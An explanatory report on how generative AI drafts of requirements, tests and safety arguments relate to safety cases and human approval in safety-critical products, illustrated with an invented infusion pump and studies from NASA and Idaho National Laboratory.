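# Generative AI Outputs in Safety-Critical Products: Links to the Safety Case and Human Approval

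## What safety cases, generated outputs and approvals are

A safety-critical product is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an infusion pump, a car, an aircraft, a reactor or a batch of injectable medicine. Before such a product is released, engineers write requirements, code, test procedures and hazard analyses, and in many industries they also write an argument that the product is safe enough to use. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or other content in response to a prompt, can now draft all of this, and some products contain a generative model that writes for the user. A *generated output* is anything such a model produces, during development or in the finished product. Someone has to decide whether to rely on that output, and on what grounds.

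### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An acceptably safe system still has some risk. The conclusion applies only to the stated use and environment, so a safety case for a pump on a hospital ward does not show that the same pump is acceptably safe in a patient's bedroom.

Most published definitions are similar. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a much-cited one from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, and BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary for automated vehicles, has almost the same wording. The glossary in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* uses a stricter definition from Issue 6 of the defence standard, which requires the argument to provide a "compelling, comprehensible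 and valid case". Under that definition, an invalid argument would not count as a safety case. The looser definition is more useful for judging generated text, because the problem there is often a document that has the form of a safety case but gives poor reasons for its conclusion.

Safety cases grew out of accidents. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the main ones were the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, as Habli and colleagues recount, and offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. High-rise housing is the latest sector to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The change reflected a different idea of regulation, in which the regulator sets goals instead of prescribing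 how to meet them. The company that builds or runs the system chooses the means and has to argue that it has met the goals. Prescriptive rules tend to lag behind the technology in a fast-changing industry.

The effectiveness of safety cases is less certain than their wide use suggests. Habli and colleagues favour them, but report critics' complaint that robust evidence of effectiveness is lacking, and grant that industries adopt the method because it looks sensible. They also warn that it can decay into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. They therefore insist that the safety case is a way of thinking about and managing safety, and that the document is only the safety case *report*. The UK government's guidance for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, draws the same distinction. A generative model can write the report, but it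 is harder to tell from the text whether anyone did the thinking.

### Claim, argument and evidence in an invented pump

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, divides a safety case into three elements: claims, evidence and argument. It does so in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which sets out what it expects from manufacturers of infusion pumps, devices that deliver fluids into a patient in a controlled manner. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or part of it, which the manufacturer must show to be true. Evidence is the test data, analysis, established fact or expert opinion that the manufacturer offers to support a claim. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence is enough for that claim. The argument is the easiest element to leave out, as when a manufacturer provides only a list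 of claims and a folder of test reports.

The example here is an invented infusion pump. Its manufacturer has a numbered list of hazards, in which H-07 is air entering a vein. FDA lists air in the infusion line as a hazard of real infusion pumps, with causes that include failure to fill the tube completely with fluid before use (incomplete priming), a loose or broken line and an incompatible infusion set. To control H-07, the manufacturer needs a safety requirement, SR-112. Its correct text is that the pump must stop within 0.5 seconds of detecting a bubble above 100 microlitres (0.1 millilitres).

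Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company, publishes the current definition as *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes how a claim follows from the claims below it. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. Other shapes record the context in which a claim applies, the reasons for a choice, and assumptions, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The arrows joining the shapes may never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

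Written out in words, one branch of the invented pump's argument has three levels:

- **Top level.** Goal G1: the pump is acceptably safe for giving intravenous fluids on a hospital ward. The strategy is to argue hazard by hazard, on the assumption that the list of hazards is complete.
- **Middle level.** Goal G2: the pump adequately controls hazard H-07, air entering a vein.
- **Bottom level.** Goal G3: the pump stops within 0.5 seconds of detecting a bubble above 100 microlitres. The solution is a bench test in which engineers inject bubbles and time the stop. Goal G4: a stop within 0.5 seconds keeps the air that reaches the patient below a harmful amount. The solution is a clinical analysis of how much air patients tolerate.

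By drawing G3 and G4 under G2, the author asserts that the two together are enough to establish it, but neither goal covers the bubbles that the detector misses, so both could be true of a pump that lets air through. This kind of objection is called a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. In SCSC's everyday example, a driver is said to be breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 mph, and the defeater is that the road may be private. Adding a goal about the detector, with its own test, would repair the pump argument. The notation makes the gap easier to find, but SCSC acknowledges that it only documents an argument and does not make it true.

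### Where a generated output can enter

**Development items** include requirements, code, tests and operating procedures that a model drafts. Engineers see each draft first, usually long before it could affect a patient, so they have time to check it, and an error does harm only if every later check misses it. Generated code is a development item even when it becomes part of the product, because engineers can examine the exact version that will ship.

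In the invented case, an engineer asks a model to draft SR-112, and the draft is correct except that it says "5 seconds" instead of 0.5. The model also proposes a trace link, which is a recorded connection between two items, from SR-112 to H-07. The link is correct because SR-112 is the requirement that deals with H-07. However, a trace link does not show that one item supports the other, and a limit of 5 seconds gives G2 very little support. If the pump is running at 720 millilitres an hour, or 200 microlitres a second, up to 1,000 microlitres more can pass in the 5 seconds after the bubble is detected, compared with up to 100 in half a second.

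The bench test will catch this if the tester takes the time limit from the clinical analysis, but if the tester copies it from the draft, a pump that stops after four seconds will pass. The SCSC standard contains a related example, a safety argument for a hypothetical insulin pump that lists the word processor used for the design documents as a possible source of error. Its grounds for dismissing this concern are that nobody has reported faults in the word processor and that testing the finished pump should reveal any defect in the documents. Both grounds are weaker for a generative model. Habli and colleagues describe language models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods as an open challenge for safety-critical use, and testing reveals a defect in a document only when the tests do not depend on that document.

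**The text of the safety case.** A model may also write the argument itself, such as the paragraph explaining why the bench test is enough for G3. Safety engineers, independent assessors and perhaps a regulator read this text, normally before release, so again there is time to catch errors. Unlike a wrong requirement, which makes the pump worse, a wrong argument gives people unfounded confidence in the pump without changing it. No bench test will expose the flaw, so somebody has to find it by reading the argument.

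Rob Alexander, a safety researcher at York, has a more basic objection. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) argues that hazard analysis, requirements elicitation and the writing of safety cases are valuable because they show engineers things about the system that they did not know. The resulting documents "are not the point", and nobody can judge from the document alone how much its makers learned. He does not rule out generative AI in this work but urges great caution. This is expert opinion, not an experimental result, though it fits what Habli and colleagues hold about the safety case and its report. The objection seems strongest for hazard lists and arguments, where the worst errors are omissions. A stop time is easier to judge because anyone with the clinical analysis can check it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

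**Content generated in use.** A version of the invented pump could write its own advice to the nurse when the air alarm sounds. Before release, the manufacturer can test the model on many sample situations and add automatic filters or a mechanism that keeps the pump stopped whatever the text says, but it cannot examine each output in advance. The last check is therefore left to a busy nurse, who reads the advice at the bedside and may act on it within seconds.

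Even that check may be missing when the output controls the machine directly. Alexander gives two examples, a model that controls treatment and one that turns spoken instructions into a car's movements. He considers both potentially extremely dangerous because developers would have almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software relies on. FDA seeks such guarantees for pumps that recommend doses. It asks the manufacturer to submit each dosing algorithm in symbolic form, define every parameter, justify the algorithm for the intended patients and verify that the calculations are correct. At present, nobody can describe a large language model in a form that a reviewer could check this way.

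### Review, approval and acceptance

Review means examining an item and reporting what is wrong with it. For safety arguments, SCSC describes a sequence of increasingly difficult steps. Reviewers first work out what the argument is, then look for structural faults such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims, then ask whether the author has explained enough for a reader to follow it, and then try to defeat it. They also audit the evidence, checking that each cited item exists and supports the claim. SCSC suggests that software could do some of the structural checks. Trying to defeat the argument takes extensive knowledge of the field, because the reviewer must notice what the author left out.

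A judge model is a language model that grades or reviews content, often another model's output. An engineer gives it the item and the criteria, and it returns a verdict or a number, called the judge score. In the invented case, the engineer passes the draft of SR-112 to a judge model, which scores it 0.94 out of 1 even though the draft still says "5 seconds". That score may be reasonable if the criteria were that a requirement should be clear, testable and linked to a hazard, because the draft is all three. How far judge scores can be trusted in general is a separate, empirical question, but the score here is at most a contribution to review.

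Approval is the recorded decision of an authorised person to accept a specific version of an item for a specific use. The approver is that named person, who has the authority to accept or refuse the item and must answer for the decision. A colleague who reads SR-112 and finds no fault has reviewed it but has not approved it. If the approver signs the version that says "5 seconds" and an engineer later corrects it to 0.5 seconds, the signature does not cover the corrected text. People with authority to approve may also take part in a review without making a decision. SCSC recommends involving those responsible for acceptance early, when the most they can usually give is a "non-negative" response, meaning that they see no serious flaw in the case as it stands.

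Acceptance by a regulator is an outside body's decision, normally about the product as a whole, on a question set by law. For most infusion pumps in the United States, the question is "substantial equivalence". FDA decides whether a new pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, and whether it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. A regulator may read SR-112 while making that decision, but the manufacturer's approver is still the person who approved it. FDA calls its decision on higher-risk devices "premarket approval", but in this report's terms that decision is acceptance.

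Regulators ask for different things in different industries. In Britain, nuclear plants, offshore oil and gas, and military aviation come under safety case regimes. FDA recommends a safety case for infusion pumps but does not require one, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. Drug manufacturing rules require written procedures approved by responsible people, and records showing that staff followed them, but no overall argument that the factory or the medicine is acceptably safe. A model can draft a pump requirement or a cleaning procedure for a drug plant, but the person who approves the cleaning procedure has no safety case goal, such as G1 or G2, to link it to, and must find the reasons for accepting it in the studies and records behind that procedure.

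## Linking a generated output to a safety claim

The model's draft of SR-112 is one sentence in a requirements file. Before that sentence can be used in the safety case, an engineer has to record which version counts, which claims depend on it, what evidence is relevant to it and when to review it again. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of record for medical devices and call it a source-linked safety item. Each item holds one candidate safety statement together with its sources, assumptions, open doubts, reviewer's decision and change history. The researchers have published an evaluation plan but no results, so the benefit is still a hypothesis.

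### Five steps from draft to claim

The engineer first gives the output an identifier, which stays the same for the life of the item, and a version, which changes with every edit. In the invented pump, the draft that says "5 seconds" is SR-112 version 1, and the text corrected to half a second is version 2. If a link named only SR-112, a test of the 5-second limit would seem to cover the half-second limit too. A hash, a short code computed from the text, can show later whether anyone has altered a version. The model's source documents need versions too because, as Gangopadhyay and colleagues point out, a risk control drafted from an outdated requirement deserves different treatment from one drafted from the current set.

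The record next names the hazard and the claims. For SR-112, the hazard is H-07, air entering a vein. The obvious claim is G3, that the pump stops in time after it detects a bubble, but the record should also name G4, that such a stop keeps the air below a harmful amount, because both claims depend on the same number.

The third step is to state whether the output serves as a claim, context, an assumption or evidence in the argument. SR-112 becomes a claim when the engineer changes "the pump must stop" to "the pump stops". It then needs supporting evidence and cannot itself serve as evidence. A generated description of the ward would be context, and a generated statement that nurses always use compatible infusion sets would be an assumption.

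Then the engineer attaches independent evidence. Evidence is independent of a draft if a mistake in the draft would not reappear in the evidence. Diverse evidence is not necessarily independent, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work on why. For example, if two test teams both copy their time limit from SR-112, their reports will share the same error.

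Finally, engineers can use the record to find what to recheck after a change. An edit to SR-112 reopens G3, G4 and the bench test, and a new edition of the clinical analysis reopens SR-112 itself. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a routine in which engineers reopen the affected GSN goals, rerun the low-effort automated analyses, redo the high-impact analyses by hand and increment the version tag on each goal that has new evidence. Whether the item also needs approval again is a separate decision.

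### Trace links and evidential support

A claim can be false even when all five steps are complete, because a record can contain a trace link that gives the claim no evidential support. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable version of the GSN notation, defines an evidential relationship as a declared relationship in which an evidence item substantiates a claim. Whoever writes the safety case declares the relationship, and the notation does not check it. Tools built on such notations often rely on the same kind of declaration. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) presents a method for choosing the cheapest sufficient set of evidence for a software change, and it takes as given which evidence applies.

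*ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) describes a very strict trace link. Many companies keep their links in spreadsheets or requirements databases, so a programmer can delete a function without any warning that a requirement depended on it. ReqToCode turns each requirement into a named element of the program's code. Programmers refer to that element in the functions that carry out the requirement and in the tests that check it. When someone retires the requirement, the build tools first issue warnings. After a grace period, the system removes the element, and code that still refers to it no longer compiles.

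The system also compares dates, which helps with rechecking. If an engineer edits SR-112 in February and nobody has touched the pump's stop function since January, the system flags a possible mismatch. Two dates rarely coincide, so the flags are useful only if somebody records which ones they have already checked. But Schlathölter concedes that the method guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness". A function that stops the pump after 4 seconds can refer to SR-112 and compile even if that is too slow. The only use Schlathölter reports is in developing the tool itself.

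Better link-checking would not close this gap. Schlathölter cites TVR, a system that uses a language model to validate links between automotive requirements and reached 98.87% accuracy on industrial data. Such a system would be correct to accept the link from SR-112 to H-07 in the invented example, because only the number is wrong.

A test of whether evidence supports a claim has to be more demanding. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety arguments, holds that evidence must distinguish a claim from its alternatives, including its negation. Suppose a bench report on the invented pump gives only a verdict of "pass" against a limit of 5 seconds. A pump that stops in 0.4 seconds and one that stops in 4 seconds would both pass, so the report cannot support a claim that the pump stops within half a second. The same bench test can support that claim if the report also lists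 the measured times.

### Moghaddam's argument graph

*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) goes further than tracing and requires evidence for every claim. A language model drafts an argument, and a conventional program, the validator, accepts or rejects the draft for the official record. The validator is deterministic, so the same draft always gets the same answer.

The draft takes the form of an argument graph, a set of items, or nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has one of six types:

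- A **claim** is a proposition that needs justification.
- A **rule** is a requirement of law, policy or procedure that constrains claims.
- **Evidence** is an excerpt from an admissible source, such as a policy, a record or a sensor log.
- An **assumption** is a premise that the available evidence does not fully support, and the system must flag it for human review.
- An **inference**, or strategy, is the pattern of reasoning that joins lower claims to a higher one.
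- An **uncertainty** is a bound or a degree of confidence attached to a claim. It does not replace evidence.

The system first organises the people, things and events in a description of the case into a structured map. It uses the map and the rules in force to search authorised sources for relevant excerpts, then supplies these to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model must return a fixed-format graph that cites an excerpt for each claim. The validator tests the graph against five conditions. If the graph meets them all, the system stores it with a provenance record of the model, sources and people involved. If it fails, the system lists the violations and enters a repair loop, in which it may search again, have the model redraft the graph or apply a person's corrections. The validator then tests the graph again.

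This guarantees that no claim enters the record unless it has at least one admissible piece of evidence or is explicitly labelled as an assumption that needs human approval. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples, such as eligibility decisions, but not with a field trial. Moghaddam gives no figures for how often real drafts would pass or how many of those that passed would be false.

### The pump draft under the five conditions

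Suppose the invented manufacturer uses this design and has the model draft the H-07 branch from SR-112 version 1. The graph then has three claims. G2 is that the pump adequately controls the hazard, G3 is now that the pump stops within 5 seconds, and G4 is that a stop within 5 seconds keeps the air below a harmful amount. A strategy node joins G3 and G4 to G2. A rule node holds the company's procedure, which requires a stated limit for every hazard and a clinical reason for that limit. An assumption node states that the hazard list is complete, and an uncertainty node gives the error of the timing equipment. The two evidence nodes are a bench report on a prototype that stopped after 4 seconds and a passage from the clinical analysis, which allows half a second.

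| Condition | What the validator checks | Result for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence completeness | Every claim has evidence or a label as an assumption that needs human approval | Pass: G3 cites the bench report, G4 cites the clinical analysis, and G2 cites both |
| Evidence admissibility | Every evidence item comes from an authorised class of source | Pass: both documents are in the controlled files |
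| Rule coverage | Every top-level claim has the subclaims and steps that the rules require | Pass: G2 has a limit and a clinical reason |
| Local non-contradiction | No claims conflict directly under the chosen consistency rules, and any known conflict appears openly as a rebuttal | Pass: G3 and G4 both say 5 seconds |
| Provenance completeness | Every generated node has links to its model version, prompt version, retrieved sources and any human edits | Pass: the system logged them all |

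The draft passes because the validator checks only whether evidence is present, not whether it supports the number. The bench report supports G3 as drafted, since 4 seconds is within 5. G4 is false, and the document attached to it contradicts it. The fourth condition checks for conflicts among claims, so it does not catch a conflict between a claim and its own evidence. The repair loop would not help either. If G4 had been submitted without evidence, the loop would have reported the omission, and the model could have fixed it by citing the clinical analysis.

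This is consistent with Moghaddam, who says plainly that linking a claim to a source does not guarantee that the claim is correct. The danger is that people will take "validated" to mean "true". The conditions are still useful. If the company's rule also required a claim about bubbles that the detector misses, the validator would reject this branch for lacking one, and so catch the gap in the pump's original argument.

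The manufacturer could make the validator stricter. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, had a model fill in 112 argument graphs. The format listed the permitted values for some fields but left one, a label for the kind of reasoning used, as free text. The model always used permitted values where they were listed, but in 24 of the graphs it entered free-text labels that were not real kinds of reasoning. Neither the validator nor a reviewing language model had any basis for flagging them. Similarly, the validator cannot check a stop time written in a sentence. If the format declares the stop time as a number with a named source, the validator can compare it with the clinical analysis and reject 5 where the source has 0.5, but this works only for fields that someone thought to declare.

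The alternative is to have someone read the evidence. Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan an evaluation in which experts grade each source as direct support, partial support, no support or contradiction. An expert who compared the clinical analysis with G4 would record a contradiction, whereas the validator records only that the two are linked.

A bench test can also expose the error if its time limit comes from the clinical analysis rather than the draft, because the 4-second prototype then fails. A more robust test replaces the time limit with a volume limit. The tester injects a bubble while the pump runs at 720 millilitres an hour, measures the air that passes after detection and compares it with the amount the clinical analysis allows, say 100 microlitres. A stop after 4 seconds lets through up to 800 microlitres. This test doesn't use the number in SR-112, so an error in that number cannot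 affect the result.

Even so, a fast prototype that stops in 0.3 seconds would pass both tests, and the wrong requirement would stay in the file until a later design took about as long to stop as the requirement allows. To find the error, someone has to compare SR-112 with the clinical analysis, or run the air test on a pump deliberately slowed to 4 seconds. That pump meets the requirement as drafted but fails the test, so the requirement must be too loose.

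### A generated summary of a test report

Suppose the manufacturer corrects SR-112, builds a faster pump and tests it 50 times with one type of infusion set. The pump stops in less than 0.5 seconds in 48 of the tests and in 0.6 seconds in the other two. A model summarises the test report in one line, "The pump stopped within 0.5 seconds in all trials", and an engineer proposes to attach that line to G3.

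The evidence here is the record of the trials, which consists of the measured times, the pump version, the infusion set and the state of the timer. The report is good evidence to the extent that it reproduces this record faithfully. The summary is at most a pointer to the report. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), on the automatic review of safety cases, includes the GSN rule that a solution makes no claims and only refers to evidence. The generated line makes a false claim, so putting it in the solution's circle gives the safety case an unsupported claim where a reader expects evidence.

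Writers in medicine and biology have described the same problem. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* warns that models may exaggerate a paper's conclusions or transfer its findings from one dataset or clinical setting to another. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports on SourceCheckup, a study that compared language models' medical statements with the sources they cited. Some answers with valid links were not fully supported by their sources, even when the models had retrieved those sources themselves. The article distinguishes between a source existing, supporting the specific claim and being adequate for the intended use. In the invented example, the bench report exists but does not support "all trials", and it would be inadequate for a claim about other infusion sets.

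G3 should therefore link to the report itself, at a stated version and page. The summary can stay beside it as a guide to its contents. Moghaddam's definition of evidence as an excerpt would exclude the summary, but only if the company enforces the distinction between excerpts and summaries, since a generated summary filed among the test reports could be mistaken for part of an authorised class of source. Summaries are direct evidence only for claims about how accurately the model summarises.

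### A generated test whose result becomes evidence

In the other hard case, the model writes both SR-112 and its bench test, a technician runs the test, and the engineer offers the result as evidence for G3. The evidence about the pump is the record of running a particular version of the test procedure on a particular pump, including the measured times, not the procedure itself. The word "pass" refers to that record, and its meaning depends on the limit. If the model copied "5 seconds" from the requirement into the test, the two match because they contain the same mistake. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the phrase "circularity of error" for the software version of this problem, in which a model derives a test's expected results from the code under test.

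The expected result also seems to be the part of a test that models most often get wrong. *Nexus* (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write tests from plain-language descriptions, then sorted the incorrect ones by cause. On six of the seven benchmarks, between about 80% and 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. The invented bench test fits that pattern because it injects the right bubble but expects the wrong time.

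Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model then writes. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for standard programming tasks, discarded those with easily found faults, and had the models write tests in different ways. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or to check their own tests, did not close the gap. Line coverage, a common measure of how much of a program the tests run, was above 90% in nearly every arrangement, so it would not have alerted an engineer to the undetected faults.

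Such tests can also obstruct later repairs. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had a model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and would fail once somebody fixed it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and the usual tools would have discarded these because they keep only tests that pass on the current code. The faults were artificial and the study assumed that no developer checked the tests, so the rates may not apply to a careful medical device company. The pump's 5-second test is weak in Charoosaei and colleagues' terms, because both the slow pump and the corrected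 one pass it.

Writing tests from the requirement, without showing the model the code, would be sound in these experiments because the description was right and the code was wrong. For the pump, the requirement itself is wrong, so a test written faithfully from it repeats the error. The limit has to come from the clinical analysis behind the requirement, and the person who sets it should not work from the draft. If a pump deliberately slowed to 4 seconds then also fails the test, the test result can count as evidence for G3, and it matters much less that a model wrote the procedure.

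No test of the pump can show that the clinical analysis is right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that every automatic check compares an item with a stated property or specification, and that none can show whether the specification meets the real-world need. If the clinicians have overestimated how much air a patient tolerates, the requirement, the test and the pump can all match the analysis, and the air can still harm the patient.

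## Whether generated safety arguments can count as evidence

Suppose the invented manufacturer now has a model write the safety argument itself, including the paragraph that explains why G3 and G4 are enough to establish G2, the claim that the pump adequately controls air entering a vein. The paragraph is well written and accurately describes the bench report and the clinical analysis, citing both by version and page, but it does not mention the bubbles that the detector misses.

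Strictly, no argument is evidence, whoever writes it. In practice, readers give a good human argument some weight of its own because it suggests that a competent engineer studied the pump and judged it safe. That judgment is a form of expert opinion, which FDA counts as evidence. A generated argument looks the same, so a reader may give it the same weight without noticing.

### The case against generated prose

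Generated text can be well formed without being true. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a literature review from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Lehman (2025) show the AI summary that Google returned for a search on safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems. The summary defined claims, evidence and arguments passably and listed steps for building a safety case. But it treated PES as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves. Graydon and Lehman borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of "bullshit" as speech produced without regard for the truth, and argue that language models reproduce patterns from their training text without knowing where those patterns apply.

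If that is right, the errors should cluster in unusual systems. Digitpatrox's *NASA finds generative AI can't be trusted* quotes the NASA memorandum's example of a submersible Lotus. The reviewers write that ordinary car safety arguments would not prepare a model to recognize that the usual water-protection ratings might not apply. This is a prediction, not a test result, and a current model might well flag something as conspicuous as a car that travels underwater, but an unusual valve in a pump would be harder to catch.

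The model also generates its argument without examining the system. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a vehicle's automated braking is safe at night. The model's answer is that infrared sensors make it safe, but the vehicle has no infrared sensors, and the engineer catches the mistake only because they know the vehicle. Giving the model the design documents makes this kind of error less likely, but its argument will still omit anything nobody wrote down, because the model has not observed the system in operation.

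Omissions are the hardest flaws to deal with in a generated safety argument, because a reader who checks every sentence can still miss them. Human authors also leave things out, but an assessor can ask them what they considered and rejected, whereas asking the model only produces more generated text.

### What the NASA review found

Graydon and Lehman examined whether scientific evidence supported the growing interest in using language models for certification. They found 14 works on language models and safety arguments: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed translating parts of an argument into a formal language for further analysis, with some works proposing more than one use.

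Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the idea worked, and the studies were of three kinds.

In knowledge checks, researchers asked the model about the notation. One group asked 13 factual questions, such as how many elements a goal structure has, and made six requests for small samples, such as a goal with two sub-goals. The answers are in manuals publicly available online. Graydon and Lehman add that, just as a picture of an aircraft is not an aircraft, drawing a correct goal is not making a safety argument.

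**Replication checks** tested whether the model could reproduce a human-written argument or set of defeaters. In one check, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors graded each as a complete match, a partial match or no match. The researchers reported that the model "completely identified more than half of all defeaters".

Comparative studies used similar output to find which model or prompt style came closest to the human version. They can rank models, but even the best model may not be good enough.

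Replication shows little, although it sounds like the most convincing of these. The human examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model may have been repeating text it had already seen. They were also small academic examples that lacked most of what the aviation standards require, and nobody had established that they were worth copying. If the invented pump's original argument were the published example, a model that reproduced G2, G3 and G4 exactly would get full marks, and a model that added the missing goal about the detector would get no credit for it.

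The review concludes that studies to date had not shown that such tools work, that there are good reasons to think they might reduce safety or fail to cut costs, and that they remain experimental. The cost argument is that automating the typing saves little, because thinking is the expensive part of a safety case. Digitpatrox quotes the memorandum on this point: "thinking is precisely the task that must be automated". The reviewers also consider trying the tools on less critical systems, but object that companies monitor those systems less closely, so the feedback would be less reliable.

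The lack of a demonstrated benefit in those studies does not prove that the approach fails, and the models they tested are now old. Even so, *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* (Kirilenko, 2025), a reply from industry, largely concedes the point. Kirilenko, who writes for Parasoft, a seller of software testing tools, believes the time savings are "very real" but agrees that a qualified person must build and sign the final argument. He says Parasoft treats its own work in this area as experimental until independent proof exists. He also suggests counting the reviewers' hours, since saving ten hours on drafting doesn't help if checking takes ten more.

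Later evidence is mixed. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison that rated model outputs "relatively good" but insufficient for certifying mission-critical systems without human intervention. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared two published sets of GPT-4o safety arguments with human versions of the same cases. They matched human-written elements to their closest generated counterparts, then checked whether the links between elements also matched. GPT-4o's versions had counterparts for 99% of the human elements in one set and 75% in the other, but the scores for matching links were only 0.18 and 0.50, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

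They conclude that the model captures content more reliably than structure, which would be a serious weakness in a document meant to connect claims to evidence. However, the original data had no links, so the researchers had GPT-4o infer them in a separate step, and some of the poor linking may come from that step. The 99% figure is also generous, because the average similarity between the texts was very low and the pairing method, as they describe it, sets no minimum similarity. The comparison used only seven human cases. The study is still a replication check, with the weaknesses that the NASA review describes.

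### The Idaho chapter

The Idaho National Laboratory went further and had nuclear safety analysts read a generated document. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a pre-release Microsoft tool running GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, to generate one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis. This type of document describes a nuclear facility's design, hazards and safety systems. The tool drafted each section from design descriptions, calculations and hazard evaluations. The facility was DOME, a test site for reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat, and the reactor inside it was hypothetical.

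The researchers gave the same form of prompt to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for one section, on the major structures. They scored each result from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), where 3 meant it met minimum expectations.

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
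| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The tool's worst error was misstating the limit on leakage from the containment building. The design document sets the limit at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a stated test pressure, but the tool wrote 10,500, a figure that no source document supports. Like the "5 seconds" in SR-112, the wrong figure has the right unit and is in the right place, so a reader can find the error only by comparing it with the source.

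The newer models got that number right, but their sections raise other questions. ChatGPT's section scored 5 for factual correctness although it never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a measurement goes out of bounds, so a high score for correctness does not show that a section is complete. Claude's section, which scored 5 on every criterion, did describe the protection system, and Sinha Roy and colleagues quote the passage as an example of good technical detail. However, the passage describes "2-out-of-4" voting, which needs four channels, and names only three, A, B and C. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a fourth channel housed elsewhere or an error in the source document, but the researchers do not comment on the discrepancy.

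Safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. The chapter described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor, and gave a power of 600 megawatts for a site limited to 20. It had few of the numbers the analysts expected. Some passages were instructions left over from the prompt, and others were fragments of conversation between the tool's AI agents. Sinha Roy and colleagues attribute some of these problems to the old model, to unfinished software that could not read tables or images, and to design values that did not exist yet.

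They also varied the search settings that decide which source passages the model receives. When they lowered the required relevance to 20%, the model added decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, which are plausible in a nuclear plant but had no clear basis in the documents for this plant. At 100%, it left out the wind and snow loads. A reader of the finished chapter could not tell which setting was used or how it had changed the text.

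The analysts nevertheless judged the chapter an acceptable first draft and estimated that starting from it would save about 50% of the time needed to write the analysis by hand. Nobody timed the work or wrote a second chapter manually for comparison. The study later calls the saving "demonstrated", which is too strong for an estimate. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025), an earlier plan for the evaluation, had given "as much as 50%" as a potential saving. It also proposed two more demanding tests: a comparison with the facility's approved safety analysis by experts who had not worked on it, and a mock review by Department of Energy staff. The case study reports neither. A direct comparison was not possible because the approved analysis follows an older template.

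### Converting a safety analysis into a licence application

A month later the US Department of Energy (2026) announced a faster and narrower demonstration. Everstar, a company that makes AI tools for the nuclear industry, used its Gordian tool to convert the preliminary safety analysis for the same generic reactor into part of an application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors. The tool generated 208 pages in one day, work that the department says normally takes a team four to six weeks. The announcement does not give a time for the expert check that followed.

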